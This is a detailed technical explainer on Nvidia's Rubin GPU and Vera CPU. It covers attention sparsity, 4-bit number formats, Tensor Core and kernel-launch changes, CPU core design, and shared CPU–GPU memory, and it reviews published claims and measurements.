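When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it attributed the 50 petaflops to "adaptive compression", a hardware feature that would speed up NVFP4 "while preserving accuracy". It did not explain how the feature works. SiliconANGLE (2026) interpreted the term as ordinary file compression, which reduces the number of bits in a file.

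In February Chu and colleagues wrote, more specifically, that the hardware detects zeros in the data as it streams through and skips them, without setting any other value to zero. This method would work automatically on models built for Blackwell. The speed would depend on the data, approaching 50 petaflops for a matrix with many zeros and falling toward 35 for one with few. They presented this as a replacement for 2:4 sparsity, and added that many engineers doubted it would work well and that the 50 petaflops might be "purely marketing".

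Nvidia's later accounts describe 2:4 sparsity applied to activations instead of weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates for each token. They change with every input, so the GPU has to choose which values to keep while the model runs, but nobody has to retrain the weights. Nvidia's July article describes using the pattern in attention. At Hot Chips in August, Nvidia extended it to most of the other large multiplications in a model and called it "adaptive sparsity", according to ServeTheHome. Nvidia said it skips "near-zero" values, most models need no changes, and operators turn it on with a software flag.

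These accounts can't all describe the same mechanism. If three numbers in a group of four are nonzero, the hardware described in February would keep all three, whereas 2:4 sparsity deletes one. The February mechanism never changes the result, but its speed depends on the data, while 2:4 sparsity runs at a fixed speed and introduces an error whose size depends on the data. The February version was also automatic, but an operator must choose to use the August version.

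A rough calculation suggests that lossless skipping would rarely help. NVFP4 normally scales each group of 16 numbers so that the largest becomes 6, and rounds anything below 0.25 to zero. If the numbers follow a bell curve, only about 7% of them are that small, and fewer than 3% of groups of four contain two zeros. Skipping would help more in models that use functions that output many exact zeros. Khaki and colleagues, of the cloud company Nebius and MIT, have since run programs on Rubin that use its 2:4 instructions for 4-bit numbers, so the hardware for those instructions certainly exists. Chu and colleagues may have misunderstood an early briefing, or Nvidia may have described the feature loosely.

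The rating itself remains odd. If 2:4 sparsity halves the multiplications, 35 petaflops should become 70. Nvidia may be assuming that only some of the work is sparse. With 60% of the multiplications at the doubled rate and 40% at the dense rate, the average is

1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 70 + 0.4 ÷ 35) = 50 petaflops

Alternatively, the chip may have to slow its clock because it would draw too much power at 70 petaflops. Nvidia's published explanations do not establish the cause.

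### Sparse attention, step by step

Attention compares the current token's query vector with the stored keys and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. Engineers stack the queries, keys and values into matrices called Q, K and V. Nvidia's July article describes the sparse version as follows:

1. The Tensor Cores multiply Q by the transpose of K, written QKᵀ, without skipping anything. This gives one score for each pair of tokens and leaves the scores in Tensor Memory, a small store that serves the Tensor Cores.
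2. As the scores leave Tensor Memory, the hardware keeps two of every four, presumably the largest, and records their positions.
3. The softmax step turns the surviving scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. It now has half as many exponentials to calculate, and Rubin also calculates each one faster than Blackwell.
4. The Tensor Cores multiply these sparse weights by the dense matrix V, using the recorded positions to skip the deleted entries.
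5. The output is an ordinary dense matrix, so the next part of the model needs no change.

Nvidia said at Hot Chips that softmax and the multiplication by V become about twice as fast. The multiplication QKᵀ takes about as much arithmetic as the one by V but gets no faster, so the two multiplications together become at most a third faster. The GPU still has to read all of K and V from memory, so decode over a long context should speed up less than prefill.

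A small example shows when the deletion does harm. Suppose that four tokens have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, in order of falling score:

| Attention | Scores | Dense weights | Weights after 2:4 | Dense output | Output after 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 8, 2, 1, 0 | 99.6%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.03% | 99.8%, 0.2% | 10.05 | 10.02 |
| Flat | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 52%, 48% | 23.8 | 14.8 |

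When attention is peaked, the two tokens have about 0.1% of the weight, and deleting them barely changes the output. When attention is flat, they have 45%, and deleting them reduces the output by more than a third. The example overstates the typical error for flat attention because the deleted tokens have the largest values. Over thousands of tokens whose values are mostly unrelated to their scores, many of the errors would cancel.

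Even when attention is peaked, the hardware can drop important tokens, because it keeps the two highest scores in each group of four rather than the highest scores across the whole context. A long number in a document may span several neighboring tokens, all of which matter. If a group's scores are 8, 8, 8 and 0, the hardware drops one of three equally important tokens, while it keeps two from a group of four irrelevant tokens elsewhere.

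### The evidence on accuracy

In July, Ibarra and colleagues objected that Nvidia had published no accuracy data and that discarding half the attention scores was "not obviously free". They also noted that the first speed results for the Vera Rubin rack, which CoreWeave had just published, did not appear to use the feature.

Nvidia in effect responded a month later at Hot Chips with measurements from Rubin hardware, in which a large Qwen3.5 language model scored about the same with and without sparsity on several benchmarks. It also showed two portraits from the image generator Qwen-Image, one made with dense 16-bit arithmetic and the other with sparse NVFP4. ServeTheHome found the portraits practically identical but called the pair "one handpicked data point". Its report gives no scores for the language model. The results address the complaint that there was no evidence, but Nvidia chose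 the models and tests.

Pruning attention scores at run time predates Rubin. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Attention Mechanism*, kept two of every four scores on earlier Nvidia GPUs and made attention 1.27 to 1.89 times as fast. Their models needed brief further training to match full attention, but Nvidia says most models can skip this step.

Qin's tests from October 2026 did without it too. They kept the two largest of every four scores before softmax in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and compared this with dense attention at a lower precision that should run equally fast. Compared with dense attention in NVFP4, the pruned Llama model scored 4 points higher on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, and about 3 points lower on GSM8K. For Qwen3, both differences were below 1 point. Across all the comparisons, Qin found that pruning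 the scores sometimes helped retrieval, probably by sharpening attention, but never helped reasoning. Because both sides of each comparison were compressed, the figures do not show how much accuracy pruning loses relative to an unmodified model.

The same tests support Nvidia's wider claim, that sparsity works throughout a model, less well. Qin also pruned the activations entering Qwen3-8B's linear layers, the large weight multiplications outside the attention calculation. The model then scored 26 points lower on GSM8K than with MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format that is less accurate than NVFP4. But Qin pruned every layer of a small model. Larger models may tolerate pruning better, and an operator could leave the sensitive layers dense.

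Qin's measurements all come from GPUs older than Rubin, on which choosing and packing the surviving attention scores took so long that sparse attention ran at about half the speed of dense attention. Chen and colleagues had avoided much of that delay by pruning inside the program that calculates the scores. Rubin packs the scores in hardware as they leave Tensor Memory, which removes the main obstacle that Qin found.

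Khaki and colleagues used Rubin to make 4-bit arithmetic more accurate rather than faster. They represent each group of four activations as the sum of two sparse groups, one on a coarse scale and one on a fine scale. Each sparse group holds two numbers, so the pair holds four, as many as a dense group. The fine group can either cover a position that the coarse one left out or correct a rounding error. For example, if the coarse group rounds 1.4 up to 1.5, the fine group can add −0.1.

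This improved the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights. Its score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 78.9% with simple 4-bit rounding to 86.7%, close to the 87.8% of the 16-bit original. But for all but the smallest inputs, single matrix multiplications took 7% to 27% longer than with the best dense 4-bit programs, and mixture-of-experts layers took 18% to 47% longer. These results show that Rubin's sparse instructions are useful, but they don't show whether a model can lose half its activations. No outside group appears to have published accuracy scores for Nvidia's own sparse mode on Rubin.

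### A wider range for scale factors

Coarser rounding is another drawback of Rubin's sparse 4-bit instructions. Ordinary NVFP4 gives every 16 numbers their own scale factor, whereas the sparse instructions that Khaki and colleagues used apply one factor to 32 positions. A single large number therefore makes the rounding coarser for 31 others instead of 15. With dense 4-bit arithmetic on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, the larger groups raised perplexity from 8.67 to 8.86, compared with 8.05 for the 16-bit original.

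Rubin also accepts a new format for the scale factors. Blackwell stores an NVFP4 scale factor as an 8-bit number with four exponent bits, which set its size, and three fraction bits, which set its precision. The remaining bit, the sign, is unused because scale factors are never negative. The new format, UE5M3, uses it as a fifth exponent bit. This raises the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero scale factors from about 230,000 to about 15 billion, with no loss of precision.

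NVFP4 also needs a 32-bit scale factor for each whole matrix because the old format has a narrow range. With UE5M3, software can omit that factor and skip a multiplication at the end of each matrix product. Ibarra and colleagues expected the wider range to reduce rounding errors in some cases. Khaki and colleagues found practically no difference on Qwen3.5-4B, where perplexity was 8.66 with the old scheme and 8.67 with the new one.

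### Weights from a lookup table

Rubin can also store weights in fewer than four bits. Ibarra and colleagues describe a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. If the index is 5, the Tensor Core takes entry 5 from the table and uses it as the weight. A block of 8 × 64 weights, or 512, shares one table, and each entry is an 8-bit floating-point number. The storage per weight is

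3 + (8 × 8) ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits

Existing software can compress weights this far but must expand them in a separate step before multiplying. Rubin's Tensor Cores look up the values during the multiplication. They can also hold a set of compressed weights and reuse it for many activations.

The eight values can be any that the 8-bit format allows. A developer can cluster them where most of a block's weights lie, or space them differently for positive and negative weights. NVFP4 uses a fixed set of 15 values, but multiplies them by a scale factor chosen separately for each group of 16 weights. The lookup format has about half as many values, and 512 weights share them. Ibarra and colleagues therefore don't assume that it is as accurate as NVFP4. They expect its accuracy to depend on how developers choose the tables and whether they train the model to suit them.

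For the memory saved, Ibarra and colleagues use Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. They put the saving at about 393.5 gigabytes, but their calculation is muddled. They quote 4.5 bits per weight for MXFP4 and then calculate with 4.25. The second figure is right for MXFP4, which shares an 8-bit scale factor among 32 weights. The first belongs to NVFP4. Redoing the sums gives:

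| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Rubin GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1,575 GB | 6 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 1,487.5 GB | 6 |
| Lookup table | 3.125 | 1,093.75 GB | 4 |

The lookup format saves 393.75 gigabytes compared with MXFP4 and 481.25 compared with NVFP4. These figures cover only the weights, so a working system needs more GPUs to hold the KV cache.

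Smaller weights also speed up decode. For the 70-billion-weight model considered earlier, the upper limit for a single user rises from about 490 tokens per second in NVFP4 to about 700. But the Tensor Cores multiply the looked-up values as 8-bit numbers, and Rubin's 8-bit rate is half its 4-bit rate. If the lookup mode reaches the full 8-bit rate, it is faster than NVFP4 when fewer than about 260 tokens share each weight the GPU fetches. With larger batches, and in the prefill of any long prompt, NVFP4 is faster.

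## The July 2026 features that keep the Tensor Cores busy

Rubin's Tensor Cores do twice as many 4-bit and 8-bit multiplications per cycle as Blackwell's, but this helps little if they are often idle. They may have to wait for data from memory, for the softmax step in the middle of attention, or for the previous kernel to finish (a kernel is one program launched on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication). In July 2026 Nvidia explained how it had widened the Tensor Cores and what it had changed around them to shorten these waits. It also announced counted writes, which speed up exchanges between GPUs.

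### One descriptor for all experts

Each SM has a Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a circuit that copies blocks of a matrix from the GPU's main memory into the SM's small, fast shared memory. To find a block, the TMA reads a descriptor, a short record of the matrix's address, dimensions, number format and strides (the distances in memory from one row to the next).

Mixture-of-experts models need many such records, because each expert has its own weight matrices. The experts' matrices have the same shape and format and differ only in their addresses. Software for Blackwell can keep a separate descriptor for every expert, which is the method Tom's Hardware describes. It can also reuse a single descriptor, and Ibarra and colleagues explain what this involves each time the kernel turns to another expert:

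1. The kernel writes the new expert's address into the descriptor in memory.
2. It synchronizes, so that the TMA can't read the old address by mistake.
3. It issues the instruction that loads the weights.

On Rubin, the kernel puts the new address in the load instruction. The TMA takes the shape and format from the unchanged descriptor and the address from the instruction, so the kernel doesn't write to memory or synchronize before the load. The instruction can also override the strides.

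Ibarra and colleagues expect this to help decode at low batch sizes. A model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers that picks 8 experts per token in each layer has to find the weights of 480 experts for every token it generates. In prefill, many tokens share each expert, so the time spent finding its weights hardly matters, but in low-batch decode an expert may serve only one token before the kernel moves to the next. But Nvidia has not said how long switching between experts takes on Blackwell, and a well-written kernel can hide some of that time by preparing the next descriptor while the current weights load.

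Rewriting descriptors has also caused errors. The release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.5*, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, list a fix for intermittent illegal memory accesses in kernels that replace the address in a descriptor. The fault affected Blackwell and newer GPUs, and developers have to recompile these kernels to get the fix.

### Twice the K dimension per step

In a matrix product C = A × B, A has M rows and K columns, and B has K rows and N columns. C has M × N entries, each a sum of K products. A Tensor Core can't compute all K products at once, so the kernel runs a loop that adds a few of them to a running total at each step.

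Take a matrix A with 2 rows and 8 columns and a matrix B with 8 rows and 2 columns, so that K is 8. The first entry of C combines the first row of A with the first column of B:

Row of A: 1, 2, 0, 3, 1, 1, 2, 4
Column of B: 2, 1, 5, 1, 3, 0, 1, 2
Products: 2, 2, 0, 3, 3, 0, 2, 8

Hardware that handles two products per step needs four steps, and its running total goes 4, 7, 10, 20. Hardware that handles four products per step needs only two steps, and its running total goes 7, 20. The other three entries of C build up in the same steps.

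According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026), the cloud company Together AI's account of its first days programming Rubin, each Tensor Core step covers 32 bytes along K on Blackwell and 64 on Rubin, in the same number of cycles. For 4-bit numbers, that is 64 and 128 values. Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit step covers 96 values, which matches its 50% advantage over Blackwell in that format. A 4-bit product with a K of 8,192 therefore takes 128 steps on Blackwell, 86 on Blackwell Ultra and 64 on Rubin. Nvidia's example, in which four steps become two, compares Rubin with the first Blackwell. Rubin's 4-bit step is only a third longer than that of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300.

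Nvidia argues that the change matters most when many GPUs share a model, because each GPU then calculates a smaller part of the output, while K often stays the same size. Suppose a weight matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the batch contains 128 tokens, and each SM calculates a block of the result that is 128 tokens by 128 columns. One GPU has 64 such blocks to distribute among its SMs. If eight GPUs divide the matrix by columns, each has only 8 blocks, but every block still needs a loop of 128 steps on Blackwell. Software can shorten the loop by dividing K among several SMs, but it then has to add up their partial sums. Rubin halves the loop without this extra work.

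The argument does not apply to matrices that tensor parallelism splits by rows, because that split divides K and already shortens the loop.

Prefill gains the most from the wider step because arithmetic limits it. Nvidia says decode also gains, even in kernels limited by memory or latency. Fewer steps reduce the time spent managing the loop, but they don't make the weights arrive from memory any sooner, so the gain should be small when decode is waiting for weights.

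### Faster exponentials for softmax

Attention alternates between two kinds of work. The Tensor Cores do the matrix multiplications, and a different part of the SM, the special function units, calculates the exponentials for softmax. Nvidia gives their speed per SM and per clock cycle, relative to Blackwell:

| GPU | 32-bit exponentials | 16-bit exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 1× | 1× |
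| Blackwell Ultra | 2× | 2× |
| Rubin | 2× | 4× |

A Rubin SM thus computes 32-bit exponentials no faster per cycle than a GB300 SM. Only a kernel that computes them in 16 bits gets the second doubling.

A longer context increases the number of multiply-adds and exponentials in the same proportion, because each attention score needs a fixed number of both. If each attention head uses vectors of 128 numbers, each score takes one exponential and 256 multiply-adds, half to calculate the score and half to apply it to the values.

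An example with invented timings shows the effect of speeding up only one kind of work. Suppose that, for one block of 8-bit attention, a Blackwell SM needs 100 cycles for the matrix multiplications and 120 for the exponentials. If the kernel overlaps them perfectly, the block takes as long as the slower of the two, 120 cycles.

| Design | Matrix cycles | Exponential cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
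| Blackwell | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Blackwell with only matrix speed doubled | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Rubin, 32-bit exponentials | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Rubin, 16-bit exponentials | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Doubling only the matrix speed saves no time here, because the Tensor Cores finish early and sit idle until softmax finishes. Doubling the speed of 32-bit exponentials as well halves the time, and computing the exponentials at the 16-bit rate makes matrix multiplication the limit again.

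The benefit depends on the number format. Rubin's Tensor Cores do no more 16-bit multiplications per cycle than Blackwell's, so the matrix work in the example would not speed up for a model that runs attention in BF16. Besides computing exponentials, softmax requires the GPU to find the largest score in each row, add up the exponentials and divide by the total. Nvidia gives no faster rate for these other operations, so they could become the next bottleneck.

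Most of the benefit should come in prefill, where the model calculates scores for thousands of tokens at a time. In decode, reading the KV cache usually takes longer than computing the exponentials. Models in which many attention heads share keys and values are the exception, because the GPU calculates many scores from each key it reads.

### Starting a kernel before the last one ends

A GPU divides each kernel into thread blocks, which run on the SMs and can finish at different times. The thread blocks of one launch form a grid. When one kernel produces data that the next one consumes, the simplest rule is to launch the consumer only after the producer's whole grid has finished. SMs that finish early are idle until then.

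Hopper and Blackwell can reduce the wait with programmatic dependent launch, which Nvidia describes in *Programmatic Dependent Launch and Synchronization*. The producer's thread blocks signal that the consumer may launch. The consumer begins with work that does not depend on the producer, such as setting up its memory, then stops until the producer is done. Nvidia's *Dependent kernel launches* explains that the consumer also has to wait for the producer to finish writing its results to memory.

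Rubin can track the dependency by thread block, so part of the consumer can start as soon as the producer blocks that supply its input have finished. For example, suppose a GPU has only four SMs and the producer has four thread blocks, one on each SM. Three of them take 10 microseconds and the fourth takes 20. The consumer has eight blocks of 5 microseconds each, and each producer block supplies the input for two of them.

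- With an ordinary launch, three SMs sit idle from 10 to 20 microseconds. If the GPU then needs 3 microseconds to start the consumer, the SMs run its eight blocks in two rounds of four and finish at 33.
- With Blackwell's method, the consumer starts up while the slow block is still running, but it can't use any of the producer's output until 20 microseconds. The two rounds end at 30.
- With Rubin's method, the inputs for six consumer blocks are ready at 10 microseconds. The three free SMs complete all six by 20, just as the slow producer block finishes. Two SMs then run the last two consumer blocks, and the work ends at 25.

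The saving disappears if every consumer block needs output from every producer block, because every consumer must then wait for the slowest producer. Matrix multiplications in decode often come close to this. Each number in the result depends on a token's entire vector, and many thread blocks may each have calculated a piece of that vector. The consumer could still start its loop along K with the pieces that are ready, if it can wait for the others one at a time. Nvidia does not explain in its July article whether Rubin supports this.

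Short waits between kernels matter most in decode, where each kernel does little work and all of them run again for every token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 10 kernels in each, or 600 per token. A gap of 1 microsecond after each kernel adds 0.6 milliseconds to each token. For the 70-billion-weight model whose weights a Rubin GPU can read in 2 milliseconds, that would lower the limit for one user from about 490 tokens per second to about 380. In prefill, the kernels run much longer, so the same gaps take up a smaller share of the time.

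Some developers already remove the gaps by merging many kernels into one "megakernel" and tracking the dependencies themselves. Ibarra and colleagues write that Blackwell's dependent launch fell far short of the overlap these developers want. Rubin's version could give separate kernels some of the same advantage.

### Larger on-chip memories and old kernels

Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, which made the software transition much easier than the one from Hopper to Blackwell. Hopper's matrix kernels do not run on Blackwell, so developers had to rewrite them. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell kernels work on Rubin in all the important libraries, including DeepGEMM, FlashMLA and CUTLASS. They consider the change in architecture small, but expect Feynman, the next generation, to require another large rewrite.

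A kernel written for Blackwell does not use the wider step along K, however. Together AI ran its Blackwell matrix multiplication kernel unchanged on Rubin and reached 14.7 petaflops in NVFP4, or 42% of Rubin's rated 35. In FP8 it reached 44% of the rated speed. The old 32-byte step limits the Tensor Cores to about 16.8 petaflops in NVFP4. The unchanged kernel still gains from Rubin's additional SMs and faster clock, and its 14.7 petaflops is well above the 10-petaflop peak of a GPU in a GB200.

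When Together AI switched to the 64-byte step and changed nothing else, the kernel ran only marginally faster. The Tensor Cores could now consume data twice as fast, but the rest of the kernel could not supply it at that rate. Fixing this took two more changes, both of which relied on larger memories inside the SM.

The first memory is Tensor Memory, which holds the running totals of a matrix multiplication. Blackwell has 512 columns of it in each SM and Rubin has 576. Each column holds 128 numbers of 32 bits, so the capacity rises from 256 to 288 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes). Together AI used the extra space to calculate two 256 × 256 blocks of the result at once instead of one, with a pair of SMs sharing the work. Two separate blocks need two sets of 256 rows from A and two sets of 256 columns from B. If one block is directly above the other, both use the same columns of B, so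 the kernel loads three sets instead of four.

The running totals of two such blocks fill all 512 columns on Blackwell and leave no room for the scale factors that NVFP4 requires. Programmers could work around this by clearing out part of the totals early, but that caused a delay they could not fully hide. Rubin has room for the 560 columns that the totals and scale factors take up together.

The second change concerned shared memory, where blocks of A and B wait for the Tensor Cores. It grows from 228 to 328 KiB per SM, although a program has to request the larger size. The extra room allows a deeper pipeline. While the Tensor Cores work on one set of blocks, the TMA can load several later sets, or stages, so a slow delivery from memory is less likely to stop the multiplication. Together AI measured the effect of this on matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers:

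| Stages | Shared memory used | NVFP4 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 202 KiB | 17.1 petaflops |
| 4 | 258 KiB | 20.6 petaflops |
| 5 | 314 KiB | 22.2 petaflops |

Only the three-stage version would fit in Blackwell's shared memory. The larger shared memory therefore accounts for a 30% gain in this test, but only once the other two changes are in place. FP8 gained less, rising from 10.9 petaflops with four stages to 12.0 with five, then falling to 11.3 with six.

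Even after this work, the NVFP4 kernel reached only about 64% of the rated 35 petaflops. Together AI says its results are competitive with those of Nvidia's own cuBLAS library and CuTe DSL programming tools, so poor programming by Together AI is unlikely to explain the gap. The company used a pre-release GPU and early software, and expects all of these results to improve.

The test also favors large matrices. A matrix with 16,384 rows resembles the prefill of a long prompt, while a decode batch may have only a few hundred tokens. Together AI found that the original Blackwell layout, with one block at a time, was still the fastest on smaller square matrices.

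### Software support and missing measurements

Nvidia released the first public software for Rubin, a developer preview of CUDA 13.4, in July 2026. The preview's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) described optimizations for specific architectures as "incomplete or disabled". The finished version of CUDA 13.4 supported Rubin, but still only as a preview, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*.

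By late 2026 developers could use most of the new features. PTX, the low-level language that CUDA programs compile into, supports inline descriptor updates through an "override" option. Together AI's kernels used the wider step and both larger memories in September. The faster 16-bit exponentials should need no new software, because the instructions for 16-bit exponentials predate Rubin. Nvidia has contributed Rubin code to PyTorch and vLLM, which many companies use to build and run models, and to Triton, a language for writing kernels. Triton's documentation page *NVIDIA Rubin* covers operations for the TMA, Tensor Memory and matrix multiplication with scale factors.

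Support for dependencies between individual thread blocks is less certain. In CUDA 13.4 and 13.5, Nvidia extended programmatic dependent launch to more of its programming tools, including Python, but it does not seem to have published instructions for the thread-block version. In September, Together AI listed "hardware native megakernels", which may refer to this feature, among the Rubin subjects it still hoped to write about.

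According to the release notes for Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, grouped matrix multiplications in the early libraries could give incorrect results on Blackwell and Rubin. Mixture-of-experts models use these operations to process many experts in one kernel. Nvidia fixed the fault in CUDA 13.5.

According to the same notes, Nvidia's library emulates FP64 matrix products on Rubin at up to 212 teraflops, slightly above the official 200, using a new Tensor Core number type called TI16. Nvidia calls the method "fixed-point" emulation, so TI16 is probably an integer format. If so, the emulation does not have to use floating-point numbers, despite Rubin's very low INT8 rate.

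Nvidia has published few measurements that isolate the July features. It gives relative rates for exponentials and counts of loop steps, but not how much any one feature speeds up a complete model. The terms of the July preview barred developers from publishing performance data collected with it, which probably delayed outside tests. Together AI's figures provide some of the missing data for matrix multiplication, but nobody seems to have published a test that runs the same model with and without inline descriptor updates or thread-block dependencies.

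## The Vera CPU and the memory it shares with the GPUs

GPUs need a CPU to run an AI service. The Vera CPU receives requests, splits the text into tokens, groups users' requests into batches and launches the GPU kernels. In training, it also reads examples from storage and prepares them before the GPUs need them, a step called staging.

Software agents add another kind of CPU work. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the model writes a patch on the GPUs. A CPU then starts a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can't damage anything else. It compiles the program there, runs the tests and returns the output to the model. If each round takes 4 seconds on the GPUs and 8 on the CPU, doubling the speed of the GPUs shortens the round from 12 seconds to 10, while doubling the speed of the CPU shortens it to 8.

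Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, also needs this kind of work because CPUs run and score many of the attempts. Nvidia says some scores arrive too late to influence the next training step, which wastes the tokens the GPUs generated.

Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for Vera claims that the company designed the chip for AI agents "from day one". By November, its CPU chief was calling it "absurd" to assume that Nvidia had foreseen the boom in agents (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*). His account is easier to believe, since fast cores and ample memory bandwidth also help many other programs.

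### The chip and its cores

Vera's predecessor, Grace, uses ready-made cores from the chip designer Arm. For Vera, Nvidia designed its own core, Olympus, which still runs Arm instructions. Programs compiled for x86 processors therefore have to be recompiled for Vera, as they did for Grace.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Hardware threads | 72 | 176 |
| L2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
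| Shared L3 cache | 114 MB | 162 or 164 MB |
| Memory | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to GPUs, both directions added | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power | 250 W | 250 to 450 W |

Nvidia listed the L3 cache at 162 megabytes in January and has listed it at 164 since June, without explaining the change.

All the cores are on one 3-nanometer die, about as large as each of Rubin's two compute dies. Chu and colleagues report that the die has 91 cores, three more than Nvidia uses, so a die with up to three faulty cores can still be sold. Unlike in Grace, the memory controllers and the input and output circuits are on separate chiplets.

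Many large x86 server chips divide their cores among several dies. Data takes longer to move between dies, so software can sometimes run faster if a program is kept close to its data. Vera's cores share one cache, and the chip's memory is a single region, so programmers have less of this tuning to do. Nvidia contrasts this with x86 servers that split their memory into as many as 32 regions. Cozma and Lam (2026) object in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* that the number of regions on those servers is a setting.

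Vera's memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type developed for phones and laptops. It has 1,024 data wires, each carrying 9.6 billion bits per second:

1,024 × 9.6 × 10⁹ ÷ 8 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² bytes per second

Memory bandwidth is about 14 gigabytes per second for each core, twice as much as on Grace. The memory comes in eight removable modules of up to 192 gigabytes each, so a technician can replace a faulty module without replacing the board. In its July white paper on Vera, which GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reprints almost in full, Nvidia says the memory draws 30 to 40 watts, while ordinary high-capacity server memory can draw well over 100.

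Nvidia designed the Olympus core to do a lot of work per clock cycle, even on code that jumps around. It can decode ten instructions per cycle. Programs such as the Python interpreter constantly jump between paths, so the core predicts which path comes next and starts on it early. It can follow two jumps per cycle.

Another circuit, the graph prefetcher, loads data whose location is hard to predict. For example, a program might read a list of customer numbers and look up each customer's record. An ordinary prefetcher can load the list early because its entries are next to one another in memory, but the location of each record depends on a number in the list. Olympus's graph prefetcher detects this pattern, reads ahead in the list and fetches the records before the program needs them.

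Cozma and Lam point out that Intel's current Granite Rapids server chips have a similar prefetcher, though it handles fewer patterns. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* had suggested that neither AMD nor Intel had one. Cozma and Lam also note that AMD used a neural branch predictor as early as 2012. Value prediction is more unusual. The Olympus core guesses the result of a slow operation so that later instructions can proceed, then checks the guess.

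### Spatial multithreading

Each Olympus core can run two hardware threads, which the operating system treats as two processors. The second thread can do background work, such as logging or handling network traffic, while the first runs an agent's code.

A core can run two threads in several ways. With time-slicing, it runs only one thread in any cycle. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), the usual method in x86 server chips, operations from both threads can execute in the same cycle, and any free unit can execute whichever operation is ready. In Nvidia's spatial multithreading, both threads also run in the same cycle, but each has its own share of the core's resources.

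As a simplified example, take a core with eight execution units. The table shows how many operations each thread completes per cycle on average:

| Operations ready, threads A and B | Time-slicing | Ordinary SMT | Fixed halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 8 in total, in varying shares | 4 and 4 |
| 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 4 and 2 |

Giving each of a core's two threads a fixed half of its units stops a busy thread from slowing the other. This makes speed more predictable, which matters to a cloud company that rents the two threads to different customers. The fixed split leaves units idle when one thread has much more to do than the other, but a thread running alone can use the core's full width.

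Nvidia's white paper depicts x86 multithreading as time-slicing, which Cozma and Lam call a major technical error. They explain that the stages of an x86 core that fetch and decode instructions usually alternate between threads, but the execution and memory stages handle both at once. They classify spatial multithreading as a form of SMT.

Threads can still slow each other down despite the partitioning, because all 88 cores share the L3 cache and the memory bandwidth, although software can limit how much of each a program uses. Nvidia therefore overstates the benefit when it claims in its datasheet that partitioning eliminates these slowdowns. Its benchmarks compare whole chips, so they do not show how much partitioning contributes to performance.

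### One address space over NVLink-C2C

In a conventional server, the CPU and GPU have separate memories and exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in hardware. To give data to the GPU, a program typically reserves space in GPU memory, copies the data there and waits for the copy to finish. It then must track which copy is current and copy the data back if the GPU changes it.

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) removes much of this work because it is coherent. Each processor keeps recently used data in its own caches, and the hardware ensures that neither uses an old cached value after the other has changed it. The CPU's LPDDR5X and the GPU's HBM4 can therefore form one address space. A program can give the GPU the address of a large table in CPU memory, and the GPU can read the few entries it needs without copying the rest. The programmer still has to make the GPU wait until the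 CPU has finished writing, since coherence does not control when each processor runs its part of the program.

Nvidia's CUDA software can also provide a single address space over PCIe, but it usually does so by moving whole pages of memory to whichever processor needs them. This is slow if the CPU and GPU repeatedly alternate in using the same data.

The link's rated bandwidth, 1.8 terabytes per second, is easy to misread. It adds the two directions together, so data moves one way at 900 gigabytes per second. It also applies to each CPU, not each GPU. Nvidia's January article lists it in a table of the Rubin GPU's connections, which suggests the opposite, but the datasheet lists it as the bandwidth of one Vera CPU. Nvidia's total for the NVL72 rack, 65 terabytes per second, confirms this:

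36 CPUs × 1.8 ≈ 65

With 1.8 terabytes per second for each of the 72 GPUs, the total would be 130. The two GPUs attached to a Vera must therefore share its bandwidth. If they share it equally, each can receive 450 gigabytes per second. At peak rates, moving 100 gigabytes in one direction takes:

| Connection | Bandwidth in one direction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink-C2C, whole link | 900 GB/s | 0.11 seconds |
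| NVLink-C2C, one GPU's half | 450 GB/s | 0.22 seconds |
| PCIe Gen6, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s | 0.78 seconds |

The whole C2C link is seven times as fast as one PCIe connection. But an x86 server can give every GPU its own 16-lane PCIe connection, so when all the GPUs are loading data at once, C2C is about 3.5 times as fast per GPU.

### Moving the KV cache out of HBM4

One of the main uses Nvidia proposes for the shared memory is storing the KV cache. The 100,000-token conversation from the earlier example occupies about 12 gigabytes of HBM4, even while the user is reading the answer or the agent is waiting for a test to finish. The serving software can move the cache to Vera's memory during the pause, freeing the HBM4 for another conversation, and copy it back when the first conversation resumes. Vera's 1.5 terabytes could hold about 125 such caches, minus the space the CPU's own programs need.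 Longer pauses may call for flash storage, which is slower but far larger.

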